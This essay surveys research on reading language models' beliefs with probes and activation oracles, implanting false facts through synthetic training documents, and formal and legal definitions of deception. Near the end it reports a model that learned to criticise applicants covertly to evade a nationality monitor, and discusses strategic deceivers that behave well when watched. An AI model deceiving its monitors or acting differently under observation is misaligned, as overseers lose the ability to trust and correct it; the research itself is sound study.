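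The last step is important because a probe with thousands of weights can learn almost any difference between the true and false training statements, including their wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests how well a classifier does from wording alone. Trained on true and false statements about cities, some of them negated, the classifier got 50 per cent on negated statements about Spanish translations, no better than guessing. With the same training and test topics, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark's probes got 96 and 99 per cent on two sizes of Llama 2. So the probes had found something in the activations besides wording.

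Probes don't always transfer so well. When researchers trained the wording classifier on statements that one number is larger than another and tested it on statements that one number is smaller, it got every answer wrong, presumably because a pair of numbers that makes one kind of statement true makes the other false. Marks and Tegmark's probe for the smaller Llama model was right only 7 per cent of the time on this test, so it may have learned something about the numbers rather than about truth. The probe for the larger model was right 55 per cent of the time.

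### A probe trained without answers

Labelled statements are no use for questions that nobody can answer. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to train a probe without labels. They wrote each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". Exactly one version is true, so the probe's outputs for the two, p₊ and p₋, should add up to 1. The method looks for a probe that makes this loss as small as possible, on average:

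Loss = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + [min(p₊, p₋)]²

The first term penalises inconsistency. The second penalises a probe that avoids inconsistency by always giving 0.5.

| p₊ | p₋ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

The loss doesn't depend on which answers are true. A probe that gives 1 to whichever answer most Westerners would choose and 0 to the other has zero loss, even on questions that most Westerners get wrong. A probe could also get zero loss from a feature unrelated to the answer, for example by giving 1 to "yes" and 0 to "no" when the question has an even number of words, and the reverse when it has an odd number. A simple probe can use only features that it can read from the activations, but a model trained on human writing could well represent popular opinion. Swapping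 p₊ and p₋ doesn't change the loss, so a probe that gave high values to falsehoods would have the same loss as one that gave them to truths.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) make this criticism in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, and report that Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues made a similar one in 2023. In Herrmann and Levinstein's earlier experiments, the method gave unreliable results when they rephrased statements using negation.

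### Accuracy and coherence

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for treating an internal representation as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the representation to match the facts on subjects we expect the model to know, because we want a model's beliefs to help explain why it performs well. A direction that showed only whether a sentence was about Europe would fail, because plenty of sentences about Europe are false. We can test accuracy with settled facts such as whether penguins can fly, but not with questions such as whether humans have free will. But scientists accept those settled facts too, so a representation of scientific consensus would pass the same test.

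Coherence requires the representation to give consistent results for related statements. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should also be consistent for sentences that join two claims with "and". Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's 2023 probes failed this condition, although they were accurate on the original statements, which contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after they had trained the probes on other negated statements.

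We can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent representation shouldn't mark both "even" and "odd" as true.

Results also depend on which layer researchers probe. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple statements without negation separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 got the answers almost exactly backwards, while those from the middle layers did well. Perhaps the early layers have processed the claim but haven't yet applied the word "not". The middle-layer results provide some support for coherence, at least for negation.

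### Whether there is one truth direction

Uniformity requires that the same method of reading the representation work across topics. A representation that tracked truth only for comparisons between numbers would fail this requirement. The obvious experiment is to train a probe on one topic and test it on others.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect five kinds of truth: true by definition, factually true, true by logic, true within a story, and ethically right. They measured how often a probe ranked a random true example above a random false one, where guessing would give 0.5. On the main model they tested, probes trained on any one kind scored over 0.95 on that kind and transferred well to the other four.

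The probes scored only about 0.55 at separating answers that a model had changed to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert from answers it had kept. When Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the subjects together, it did well on all of them, including this one. So a shared direction seems to exist, which supports uniformity, but a probe trained on one subject may not find it. This makes a probe less useful for an unfamiliar subject, because nobody can be sure the training subjects were varied enough.

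Herrmann and Levinstein say that uniformity is partly for our convenience, because a representation that varied unpredictably between topics would be hard to find. But someone whose brain stored facts about numbers and faces in different ways would still have beliefs about both. Uniformity therefore seems more suitable as a requirement for measuring belief in practice than as part of its definition.

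### Why use requires intervention

A network can contain something like the coin checker's lamp. Suppose a model computes whether a statement is true and stores the result in two places, but its later layers read only the first. A probe would work equally well on both. Collecting more statements wouldn't show which record the model uses, because the two would always agree. To find out, we have to change one record while leaving the other alone and see whether the output changes.

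Marks and Tegmark tested whether a model uses a direction they had identified in its activations. They asked the model whether a statement was true and shifted its activations from the "true" side of the direction to the "false" side. Worse answers after the shift are evidence that the model was using the direction. According to *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), Kenneth Li and colleagues showed in 2023 that similar changes could make models more truthful.

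However, such a change might only make the model more likely to output the word "false". *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) discusses a similar problem, which is that the model's representation of a belief overlaps with its representation of the next word, so editing the first may also edit the second. The researchers therefore also tried changes that did not alter the predicted next word, and report that these had a distinctive effect on the model's representations.

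Herrmann and Levinstein describe a test that would be harder to pass by accident. Researchers give a model a prompt in which it is raining and someone who wants to stay dry can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. They then shift the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation as a belief, since the prompt contains no question about whether anything is true.

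The results so far are mixed. Ying and colleagues found that pushing activations along a direction specific to one subject made a model more confident in correct answers, while pushing along the direction shared by all the subjects made it slightly worse. The direction that best satisfied uniformity therefore did worst on use, which counts somewhat against the idea that a single representation should satisfy both criteria.

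A model may be using a representation even if editing it has no effect, because the model may have stored the same information in several places. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) describes a model trained to make recommendations by updating its beliefs about four features. Changing a belief at one word and one layer had no effect. When the researchers changed it at several words and across layers 18 to 25, the recommendations matched the new belief with an accuracy of 0.77. That figure gives equal weight to cases where the recommendation should change and cases where it shouldn't, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. This is fairly good evidence that the model used the representation, though some of its recommendations apparently depended on other things.

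*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small text grid. Before the model began to reason, probes on its activations could predict with perfect accuracy whether it had the key, in situations the probes hadn't been trained on. But in three cases the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and walked into the wall anyway.

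They also tried to steer the model towards a particular move by editing activations that showed how close it was to a decision. The model made that move 3.6 per cent of the time, no more often than after a random edit. Adding a sentence to its written reasoning, saying that its second choice was correct, changed its preferred move in 62.5 per cent of cases even when it had been at least 95 per cent sure. Okcu and colleagues don't conclude that the model ignored the information in its activations, since other edits might have worked. The edited activations also concerned how decided the model was, not where it was on the grid. But in a model that reasons in writing, some of the vehicles may be in the text.

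The coin checker easily satisfies the use condition, since forcing it into Q makes it accept an empty slot. It does worse on coherence, because it has no states for combinations such as "there is a quarter in the slot and it is raining". Q is also more accurate when read as "disc of the right size" than as "quarter".

### Implanting false beliefs

A capable model's beliefs about simple facts are mostly true, so tests on such facts can't easily show whether a representation tracks the truth or the model's beliefs. Researchers can separate the two by giving a model a false belief.

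Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to implant 24 false facts in a language model, ranging from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They compared three methods: stating the false fact persuasively in the prompt, editing the parts of the model that seemed to store the true fact, and training the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as articles and textbooks, written as if the false fact were true. They mixed these documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages so that the model wouldn't bring up the false fact all the time.

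One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). To test whether models used such a fact in related tasks, Slocum and colleagues asked them to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance costs. They also told the models that they might have learned something false, and had another model argue with them over four turns. Prompting and training on documents both affected the models' answers on the related tasks, but the prompted models often abandoned the false fact when challenged. Models trained on documents usually kept it unless it was wildly implausible. Direct editing did poorly on all of these tests.

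Slocum and colleagues then applied a truth probe trained on ordinary general knowledge. In models trained on documents to implant a falsehood, the probe usually classified the falsehood as true and the real fact as false. This supports uniformity, since the same probe worked for ordinary and implanted facts. It also suggests that the probe measures something closer to belief than to truth. But the probe gave similar results for prompted models, which often stopped asserting the claim when challenged, so a probe result doesn't show that a belief will last.

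The evidence for coherence is weaker. A model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. As for use, something the model had learned clearly guided its code and estimates, but nobody altered the activity that the probe read, so these experiments don't show that this activity was responsible.

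In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues looked for any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, and also used 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one. The probes detected most of the falsehoods, but missed all the invented events from after the model's training data ended and three of the five from before. Even when the probes succeeded, they may not have detected disbelief, because the invented documents contained more expressions of surprise than normal text, and the probes could have detected the traces these left.

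Training a separate model for each falsehood takes a lot of compute. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single model to accept whatever appeared in a special tag in its prompt. They counted a response as a success if the model acted on a false fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions about facts the model hadn't seen in training, the success rate was 9 per cent for the original model, 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000.

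Sutradhar and Roger also translated the model's internal activity into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". These were common when the original model processed a false fact from the tag. In the trained model, they were about as rare as they were for true facts. This is some evidence that the trained model wasn't internally representing its statements as false, and it supports uniformity, because the effect extended to new facts. But the model dropped its claims more readily when challenged than models trained on a single falsehood, so its beliefs were less stable. Sutradhar and Roger didn't test use by changing the activity. Rewarding the model for not mentioning the prompt raised the success rate, but they admit that this made the rate harder to trust, because they were training against their own measure.

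### Logging a system's thoughts

All these experiments concerned only belief, and they tested statements that researchers had chosen in advance. Chalmers proposes a broader programme, propositional interpretability, in which researchers would work out a system's beliefs, goals and degrees of belief from the computational facts about it and any relevant facts about its surroundings. Lewis posed a similar problem in 1974, when he asked what an imaginary man called Karl believes and wants, given all the physical facts about him.

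Chalmers's practical goal is a "thought log" that records these states as they occur. A chess program's log might record that the program has the goal of winning, judges with 80 per cent confidence that a certain queen move will win, and so adopts the goal of making that move. The log has to record whole propositions, not just which concepts are active. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. The log also has to record the system's attitude to each proposition, because believing that there has been an earthquake is very different from wanting one.

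Existing methods each provide part of what a log would need:

| Method | What it can find | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting a model's activity and restoring it piece by piece | Which activity helps the model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris | Covers one fact at a time, and edits based on it are fragile |
| Probes | Whether the model represents a chosen statement as true | Needs known answers for training, and doesn't clearly extend to goals |
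| Sparse autoencoders, which redescribe activity using a few active units out of millions | Concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge | Mostly finds concepts, not whole propositions |
| Reading the model's written reasoning | Whole sentences, sometimes including goals | The reasoning may be incomplete or misleading |

After researchers edit a model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it may recommend flying to Rome to see it. But if they ask it to complete a sentence about a tower in Rome, it doesn't name the Eiffel Tower. This fragility is a failure of coherence by Herrmann and Levinstein's standards.

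In 2024, Jiahai Feng and colleagues made some progress on decoding propositions from a model's activity. They trained one probe to find names, another to find countries, and a third to find which name went with which country. By combining the probes, the researchers could decode propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy", but the method covered only a small, prearranged set of subjects.

A complete log may be impossible in principle. Anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that either it is raining or the Moon is made of cheese, and so on without end. A log would therefore have to record only active or important beliefs. Chalmers also accepts that nobody has a complete theory of what gives internal states their content. He thinks such a theory would probably have to mention both the information a state carries and how the system uses it. He doesn't require a language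 of thought, and he avoids the question of whether AI systems have minds by including simpler states, such as a thermostat's representation of the temperature.

### Asking another model

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) use language models, which they call oracles, to read activations. They take activations from the model they are studying, insert them into the oracle's processing and ask it a question in English. They trained each oracle on about a million examples. Some were questions about a model's hidden instructions, some were yes-or-no questions such as whether a statement was true, and the rest required the oracle to predict nearby words.

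One test used models that hinted at a secret word but had learned never to say it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method based on internal activity. In another test, models followed coded instructions they had learned not to reveal. The oracle identified the instructions 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the best earlier method.

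An oracle might get such answers by reconstructing the text from the activations and reasoning about that. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on biographies of 100 invented people. They then gave the models only a person's name and asked the oracle for details, such as the person's favourite food, that reconstructing the text would not reveal. Oracles for three openly available models got about 14 per cent right, up from about 5 per cent without oracle training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35 per cent. The low scores may partly reflect limitations of the models under study, which answered open questions about these people correctly over 80 per cent of the time but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists text reconstruction among the reasons why oracles are hard to evaluate.

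These results give some support to uniformity, because one oracle can answer questions about many subjects, including some unlike those it was trained on. They support accuracy only weakly, and the oracles often guess when they have little evidence. They don't test use, and Karvonen and colleagues accept that an oracle doesn't expose a mechanism that researchers could check by intervening. An oracle's answer could still suggest which belief to look for and alter. But the answer can't be part of what makes the belief real, because the oracle learned from human language and labels how to describe activations, and a mechanistic definition can't depend on an interpreter trained that way.

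## What it takes for a machine to deceive or be deceived

Developers want to read a model's beliefs partly because they worry it might deceive them. On the traditional definition, you deceive someone if you intentionally cause them to believe something false that you don't believe yourself. A mechanistic definition has to replace the victim's belief and the deceiver's belief and intention with something physical or computational. A customer who puts a fake coin into a vending machine has a mind, so the only doubt is whether the machine has a false belief. When a language model misleads a user, the doubts are about what the model believes and intends.

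The traditional definition may be too narrow even for people. A big bet at poker may not convince your opponent that you have a strong hand, but it can worry him enough to make him fold. Many animals also mislead each other without being able to intend anything. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, examine a definition by the philosopher Brian Skyrms that covers both cases and could apply even to bacteria.

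### Signals that move probabilities

Skyrms studied how signals get their meaning using a type of game that David Lewis introduced in 1969. A sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal. A receiver, who can't observe the state, sees the signal and chooses an act. Both players' payoffs depend on the state and the act. Neither player needs a mind, because the receiver's probability for each state can be how often that state occurs when the sender gives a certain signal.

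Skyrms's 2010 definition has two parts:

- A signal misleads if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of a state that isn't actual.
- A misleading signal deceives if senders use it systematically and it benefits the sender at the receiver's expense.

To decide who benefits, Skyrms compares each player's payoff with what it would have been if the receiver had known the true state.

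Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, give Skyrms's measure of how much information a signal m carries about a state q:

I(m, q) = log₂ [P(q given m) / P(q)]

The result is positive if the signal makes the state more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. In our example, the customer is the sender, and the signal is an object whose weight and diameter put the checker into Q:

| State | Probability before the measurement | Probability given Q | Information |
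|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter | 0.900 | 0.989 | +0.14 bits |
| Slug | 0.100 | 0.011 | −3.17 bits |

When the object is a slug, the signal misleads because it raises the probability of the false state and lowers the probability of the true one. The customer gets a free drink, and the owner loses the cost of the can, say 20 cents. If the checker had detected the slug, it would have rejected it, and neither the customer nor the owner would have gained or lost anything. So if customers use such slugs regularly, this is deception by Skyrms's definition. When the checker rejects a real quarter, the signal also misleads, since it lowers the probability of a quarter from 0.9 to 0.1, but this is just an error, because the customer doesn't benefit.

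It is unclear whether the receiver is the checker or the owner. The checker receives the signal but loses nothing by accepting a slug, while the owner, who loses money, isn't there and can recognize the slugs when he empties the coin box. We could treat the machine and its owner as a single receiver, with the machine's probabilities and the owner's payoffs. That gives the natural answer, but it again makes the result depend on what the owner wants, since his loss matters only because he wants the money. A bacterium is a better case for Skyrms, because its own survival can depend on how it responds to a signal.

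### Predatory fireflies

Female fireflies of the genus Photuris hunt males of another genus, Photinus. When a Photuris female sees one of these males, she may imitate the flashes of females of his species. If he comes to her, she eats him. Skyrms thought this clearly counted as deception.

Suppose that of every 100 places where a male might look, ten contain a Photinus female, two contain a Photuris female and 88 contain neither. Both kinds of female always flash at him. The figures are invented:

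| | Photinus female | Photuris female | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a flash | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| After a flash | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 |

A flash from a predator raises the probability of a false state (that a mate is present) from 0.10 to 0.83. The flash therefore misleads by Skyrms's definition, and it benefits the predator at the male's expense.

But the flash also raises the probability of the truth, from 0.02 to 0.17. The odds of a mate rather than a predator are still five to one, and the male has learned only that one or the other is there. Fallis and Lewis compare this to a street performer who hides a ball under one of three cups. If the ball is under the second cup and you lift the third and find nothing, the probability you give to the first cup rises from a third to a half, even though the ball isn't there. But you have ruled out one wrong answer, and nobody would say you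 had been misled.

Skyrms's definition has another odd consequence. Suppose there are three possible states and the first is actual. One piece of evidence moves their probabilities from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (2/5, 2/5, 1/5), and another then moves them to (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). Each raises the probability of a false state, so each counts as misleading. Yet together they make the true state more likely and both false states less likely.

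Fallis and Lewis therefore say that a signal misleads only if it makes the probabilities less accurate overall. They accept that, on this view, the Photuris female doesn't deceive the male once her mimicry is well established. Her ancestors did deceive males when the mimicry was new and a flash was still much more likely to come from a mate than from a predator. They admit that the established mimicry seems like deception, but they call it merely sneaky.

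It is hard to accept that a signal deceives only if it changes the receiver's odds. Suppose that one in six people who phone claiming to be from your bank are thieves. A thief who makes this claim may leave your odds at five to one that he is from the bank, but if you believe him and give him your password, he has surely deceived you. You acted as though he was from the bank, rather than just assigning a probability to it. The male firefly also behaves as he would if he had found a mate.

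One could reply that a signal means whatever its usual pattern of use makes it mean. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, an online post, asks what "dog" would mean if someone said it about dogs four times out of five and about trees the rest of the time. It could mean "dog", and one use in five would be a lie, or it could mean "probably a dog, but perhaps a tree". The post says sender-receiver games seem to favour the second answer. This is the disjunction problem again, since we can excuse any lie by widening the signal's meaning to cover it.

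### Where the probabilities start

Measuring accuracy gives the right answer for the slug if we start from the moment when an object arrives. There are then only two possible states, so when the probability of the true one falls, every sensible measure agrees that the checker is worse informed. But suppose we start earlier, and the slot is empty nine-tenths of the time:

| | Empty | Quarter | Slug |
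|---|---|---|---|
| At a random moment | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Given Q | 0 | 0.989 | 0.011 |

The slug has now slightly raised the probability of the true state. The logarithmic measure depends only on that probability, so the slug has improved the checker's information according to this measure. But the slug has misled the checker according to the Brier measure, which adds up the squared errors in all three probabilities. The Brier score rises from 1.80 to 1.96 when the slug arrives, and lower scores are better.

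Fallis and Lewis acknowledge that nobody has established which measure is correct, or whether only one is. Starting when an object arrives is defensible because the checker doesn't measure anything until then. But it is still a choice, as was deciding which runs were possible when we defined knowledge by a machine's local state.

### Why benefit matters

A definition has to distinguish deception from accident, and without intentions to appeal to, Skyrms relies on benefit. Fallis and Lewis argue that he measures it in the wrong way. In one of their games, the females of an imaginary species are either terrestrial or amphibious, and a male chooses where to mate after receiving a signal. An amphibious female can send one of three signals:

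| Who sends the signal | Where the male takes her | Her payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Only amphibious females | Water | 0 |
| Terrestrial females, twice as often as amphibious ones | Dry land | 4 |
| Both kinds equally often | Beach | 12 |

If the female sends the second signal, she misleads the male. She gets 4 and he gets nothing, whereas if he had known the truth, she would have got nothing and he would have got 10. So she deceives him, by Skyrms's definition. But she would have done much better with the third signal, which gives him no information. With the frequencies that Fallis and Lewis assume, her signals earn her 4.5 on average, which is more than the 4 she gets by misleading him, so natural selection would make the misleading signal rarer. A few females may be sending it by mistake. To rule out such accidents, a definition of deception has to require that the benefit explains why the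 misleading signals continue.

Slugs pass this stricter test if people keep making them the right size because slugs of that size work. Fallis and Lewis also drop the requirement that the receiver lose something, because we often deceive people for their own good.

Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed that a deceptive use of a signal is one that would undermine the signal if it became common. The slugs fit this well. If the owner makes 5 cents on each can he sells for a quarter and loses 20 cents on each can he gives away for a slug, he can afford to keep the checker until a fifth of the objects it accepts are slugs. The people who use slugs therefore depend on honest customers. But a signal can apparently be deceptive even if its misleading use would not undermine it by becoming common. Fallis and Lewis describe another mating game in which the male's best response to a misleading signal stays the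 same however often females send it. If all amphibious females pretended to be terrestrial, he would still do best by going to the beach.

### Deception as a function

Artiga and Paternotte think a definition of deception shouldn't depend on who benefits. In an example they take from Frans de Waal, a chimpanzee called Yeroen hurt his hand in a fight with another male, Nikkie, and afterwards limped only when Nikkie was around. If the limp stopped Nikkie from attacking, it deceived him, whether or not attacking would have benefited him. People also tell lies that harm them a little and help someone else a lot. Artiga and Paternotte found no real examples of other animals harming themselves by deceiving, but they can imagine some and don't want a definition to rule them out.

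They also deny that deception requires a signal. The sea dragon, a relative of the seahorse, deceives predators by looking like seaweed, so they don't notice it. It would be odd to say it is signalling to them.

On their own definition, something is deceptive if:

- it has the function of causing misinformation, or of preventing another creature from acquiring some piece of information, and
- it actually causes misinformation.

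As in teleosemantics, a thing's function is an effect that explains why the thing exists. Photuris females flash as they do because natural selection favored flashes that make males respond as if to a mate. This definition excludes honest mistakes. Some capuchin monkeys give false alarm calls to scare more dominant monkeys away from food. If a monkey gives the same call because it has mistaken a branch for a predator, it misinforms the others, but misinforming them isn't why monkeys give alarm calls. To count false alarms near food as deception, though, we have to treat them as a separate trait with its own history, since the function of alarm calls in general is to warn.

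Whether the male firefly is misinformed depends on what misinformation is, which Artiga and Paternotte deliberately leave open. If it means less accurate probabilities, Fallis and Lewis's objection applies. But if we use teleosemantics, the male has an internal state whose function is to respond to females of his own species, and that state is false when a predator causes it, however often this happens. This seems the better answer, because it explains why the male is wrong on this occasion without denying that he is responding sensibly to the odds.

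The same approach works for the coin checker if Q means "quarter" and not "disc of the right size". A slug made to the weight and diameter of a quarter has the function of causing a false Q, so it deceives the checker. A worn washer that a customer inserts by mistake may cause the same voltages, but it has no such function, so it causes only an error. The difference lies in the disc's history, which seems right.

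Artiga and Paternotte also want their definition to cover human lies, so they allow a function to come from an intention. For example, they say the function of Bill Clinton's denial of an affair was to produce a false belief, because he intended it to. The definition is mechanistic when the function comes from natural selection, but for a human lie it still needs a mechanistic account of intention.

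### Acting as if one had seen it

In 2023 Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues defined belief, intention and deception by how agents would behave in different circumstances. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates these definitions and tests them in two small games. It uses causal diagrams like those Friedl and colleagues used to define honesty. In this framework, an agent is any system that would change its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently.

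An agent believes a statement φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false. The agent intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. The test is whether the agent would be willing to switch to the other policy if the outcome were guaranteed.

S deceives T about φ if:

- S intentionally causes T's decision,
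- T believes φ, and φ is false, and
- S doesn't believe φ.

In their war game, S is a commander whose army is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. He knows which it is, and he can defend or retreat. The enemy, T, sees what he does and decides whether to attack. The enemy gets 1 point for attacking a weak army or leaving a strong one alone, and otherwise nothing. The commander gets 2 points if there is no attack, and 1 more for doing what suits his army, which is defending if it is strong and retreating if it is weak. So if the army is weak, his payoffs are:

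| | Enemy attacks | Enemy doesn't attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | 0 | 2 |
| Retreat | 1 | 3 |

The commander's best policy is always to defend, and the enemy's is to attack only if he retreats. Suppose that the army is weak and he defends anyway. We can check each condition:

1. If the enemy were certain not to attack, the commander would retreat, since 3 is more than 2. So he was defending in order to prevent an attack, and he intentionally caused the enemy's decision.
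2. The enemy doesn't attack, just as if it had seen that the army was strong. It would have attacked if it had seen that the army was weak. So it believes that the army is strong, which is false.
3. The commander would defend whatever he observed about his army, so he doesn't believe that it is strong.

The commander has therefore deceived the enemy. The test doesn't depend on what either side is made of, so a program could apply it to two other programs.

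But the third step also implies that the commander doesn't believe his army is weak, although he has just seen that it is. By this definition, an agent has no beliefs about anything that doesn't affect its decision. This is odd, since a person who always carries an umbrella can still believe that it is raining. We could give the commander a wider range of decisions, such as whether to bet on the strength of his army, but then his beliefs would depend on which decisions we include.

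By Skyrms's definition, however, the commander can't have misled the enemy in this game. Weak and strong armies both defend, so the enemy learns nothing about the army's strength from seeing it defend, and the probability that it is strong stays at 0.9. Fallis and Lewis would presumably say that he only kept the enemy ignorant.

The disagreement arises because the causal-game definition requires S to cause T's decision, but not T's false belief. Suppose a customer has read in a newspaper that a painting is genuine. The dealer knows it is a fake, says nothing about it, and persuades him to buy it by offering a discount. The definition counts this as deception, because the dealer intentionally caused the decision and the customer has a false belief that the dealer doesn't share. The dealer behaved badly, and some people would say he deceived the customer by keeping quiet. But the definition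 would give the same result if the customer had refused to hear anything about the painting's history. It would be better to require that S intentionally cause or maintain the belief.

The coin checker doesn't qualify as an agent here, because it would keep accepting discs of the right size whatever happened as a result. But an engineer or owner would change it. If we count the owner and the machine together as T, they accept the slug as though they had seen a quarter, and would have rejected it if they had seen that it was a slug. So the slug can deceive the owner and machine together, though not the checker by itself.

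The result of the test for the customer's intention depends on which alternative we compare his behaviour with. If the alternative is to put nothing in, he used the slug to get the machine to accept it, since he wouldn't have used it if drinks were free. If the alternative is to pay with a quarter, he would prefer the slug even if the machine were certain to accept either, because it saves him money. By this comparison, he didn't intend to cause the machine's decision. Someone applying the definition therefore has to choose the right alternative policy.

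Sahbane and colleagues turned the definition into a program that checks every possible situation in a game for deception. In their second game, one agent sees a number from 0 to 2 and the other has to bet on what it is. One time in ten, the first agent would gain more from a particular wrong bet. They tried to prevent deception by removing the first agent's influence over the second during training. This worked in the war game, but in the number game the agents learned nothing useful, because that game depends on the first agent influencing the bet. Their other method rejected any new policy that the program classed as deceptive. In both games, it produced honest agents that did as well as honest agents could. The program can check every situation only in tiny games like these.

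### Tricked machines and the law

Courts and legislatures have also had to decide whether the victim is the machine or its owner. English law traditionally held that deception required a human mind to deceive, the view behind Baroness Scotland's 2004 statement about machines. Decades earlier, lawyers had already noticed the gap this rule left. An appendix to the Law Commission's *Fraud* (2002) describes a provisional 1974 proposal to criminalise fraudulently manipulating machines that provide a service or facility for payment.

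Prosecutors can avoid the problem by charging the customer with theft. In Kennison v Daire (1986), a man had closed his bank account but kept his card, and used it to take $200 from a cash machine that was offline and couldn't check his balance. The High Court of Australia upheld his conviction for larceny. It held that the bank hadn't consented to the withdrawal merely by programming the machine to pay anyone with a valid card and number. The court didn't need to decide whether he had deceived the machine, since the money belonged to the bank and the machine couldn't consent on the bank's behalf.

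German law treats computer fraud as a separate offence from ordinary fraud. Ordinary fraud under the German Criminal Code requires the offender to cause a mistake in somebody's mind. Section 263a, on computer fraud, instead requires the offender to influence the result of data processing, for example by using incorrect data or by using data without authorisation. This comes close to a mechanistic definition of being deceived, although the offender must still intend an unlawful gain.

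Under the UK's Fraud Act 2006, fraud no longer requires the victim to be mistaken. According to the UK government's *Post-legislative Assessment of the Fraud Act 2006* (2022), the reformers thought that the old deception offences were too specific, overlapped and were out of date. Under section 2 of the Act, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation in order to gain something or cause a loss, even if nobody believes it and the attempt fails. Section 2(5) adds that a person can make a representation by submitting it to a system or device designed to receive, convey or respond to communications, with or without human intervention. This clearly covers typing a false card number into a website, but it is more debatable whether it covers putting a slug in a coin slot.

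New South Wales kept the word "deception" but extended it to causing an unauthorised response from a machine. Stacks Law Firm's *Was the man who made a bank withdrawal of $2 million* describes a prosecution that relied on this extension because the customer hadn't deceived the bank. A court sentenced him to four and a half years in prison for withdrawing money he didn't have, but the Court of Criminal Appeal acquitted him in 2016. So even under the wider definition, it isn't necessarily deception to get money from a machine when a careful bank clerk would have refused to hand it over.

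These laws replace the victim's belief with something easier to establish, but they still depend on the offender's state of mind. They don't help when the party whose knowledge matters is acting through a program. In Quoine v B2C2 (2020), a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore led B2C2's trading program to sell one currency for another at about 250 times the market price. The program's developer had set that price in case the program lacked market data. Quoine cancelled the trades and argued that B2C2 had known the buyers were making a mistake.

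The program followed fixed instructions, so most of the judges in Singapore's Court of Appeal asked what its programmer had known or foreseen from when he wrote it until the trades took place. They found that he hadn't been trying to exploit a mistake, and ruled that the exchange had no right to cancel them. Lord Mance disagreed. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone wrong.

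The majority's approach works well for a program whose author chose its prices, because we can ask the author about them, much as we might ask an engineer why the coin checker accepts certain discs, but less well for a program that learned its strategy in training, because there may be no programmer who knew anything about that strategy. In a 2025 discussion paper on AI and the law, the Law Commission of England and Wales warned that autonomous systems might cause harm for which no person was liable.

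### Testing a deception detector

Developers of AI systems want to detect deception before it does harm. Some researchers have trained probes for this, and others ask the model follow-up questions. To test these detectors, researchers need examples in which they already know whether the model is being deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't have enough examples they can be confident about. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something.

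A learned habit can look just like a strategy to deceive. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog might be trying to mislead its owner, or it might have learned that whining opens doors. We could test this by seeing whether it tries something else when the owner is obviously sceptical. In another example, researchers trained a language model to summarise loan applications, rewarding it for favouring certain nationalities but penalising it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically. The model could have been planning to fool the monitor, or it could have picked up a habit of criticising people from certain countries.

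Artiga and Paternotte's definition wouldn't help separate these cases, because a habit can have the function of misleading a monitor if training rewarded it for doing so. Smith and colleagues don't deny that such habits matter. But developers can often find and correct a habit by observing the model's behaviour, whereas a strategic deceiver might behave well whenever it thought they were watching.

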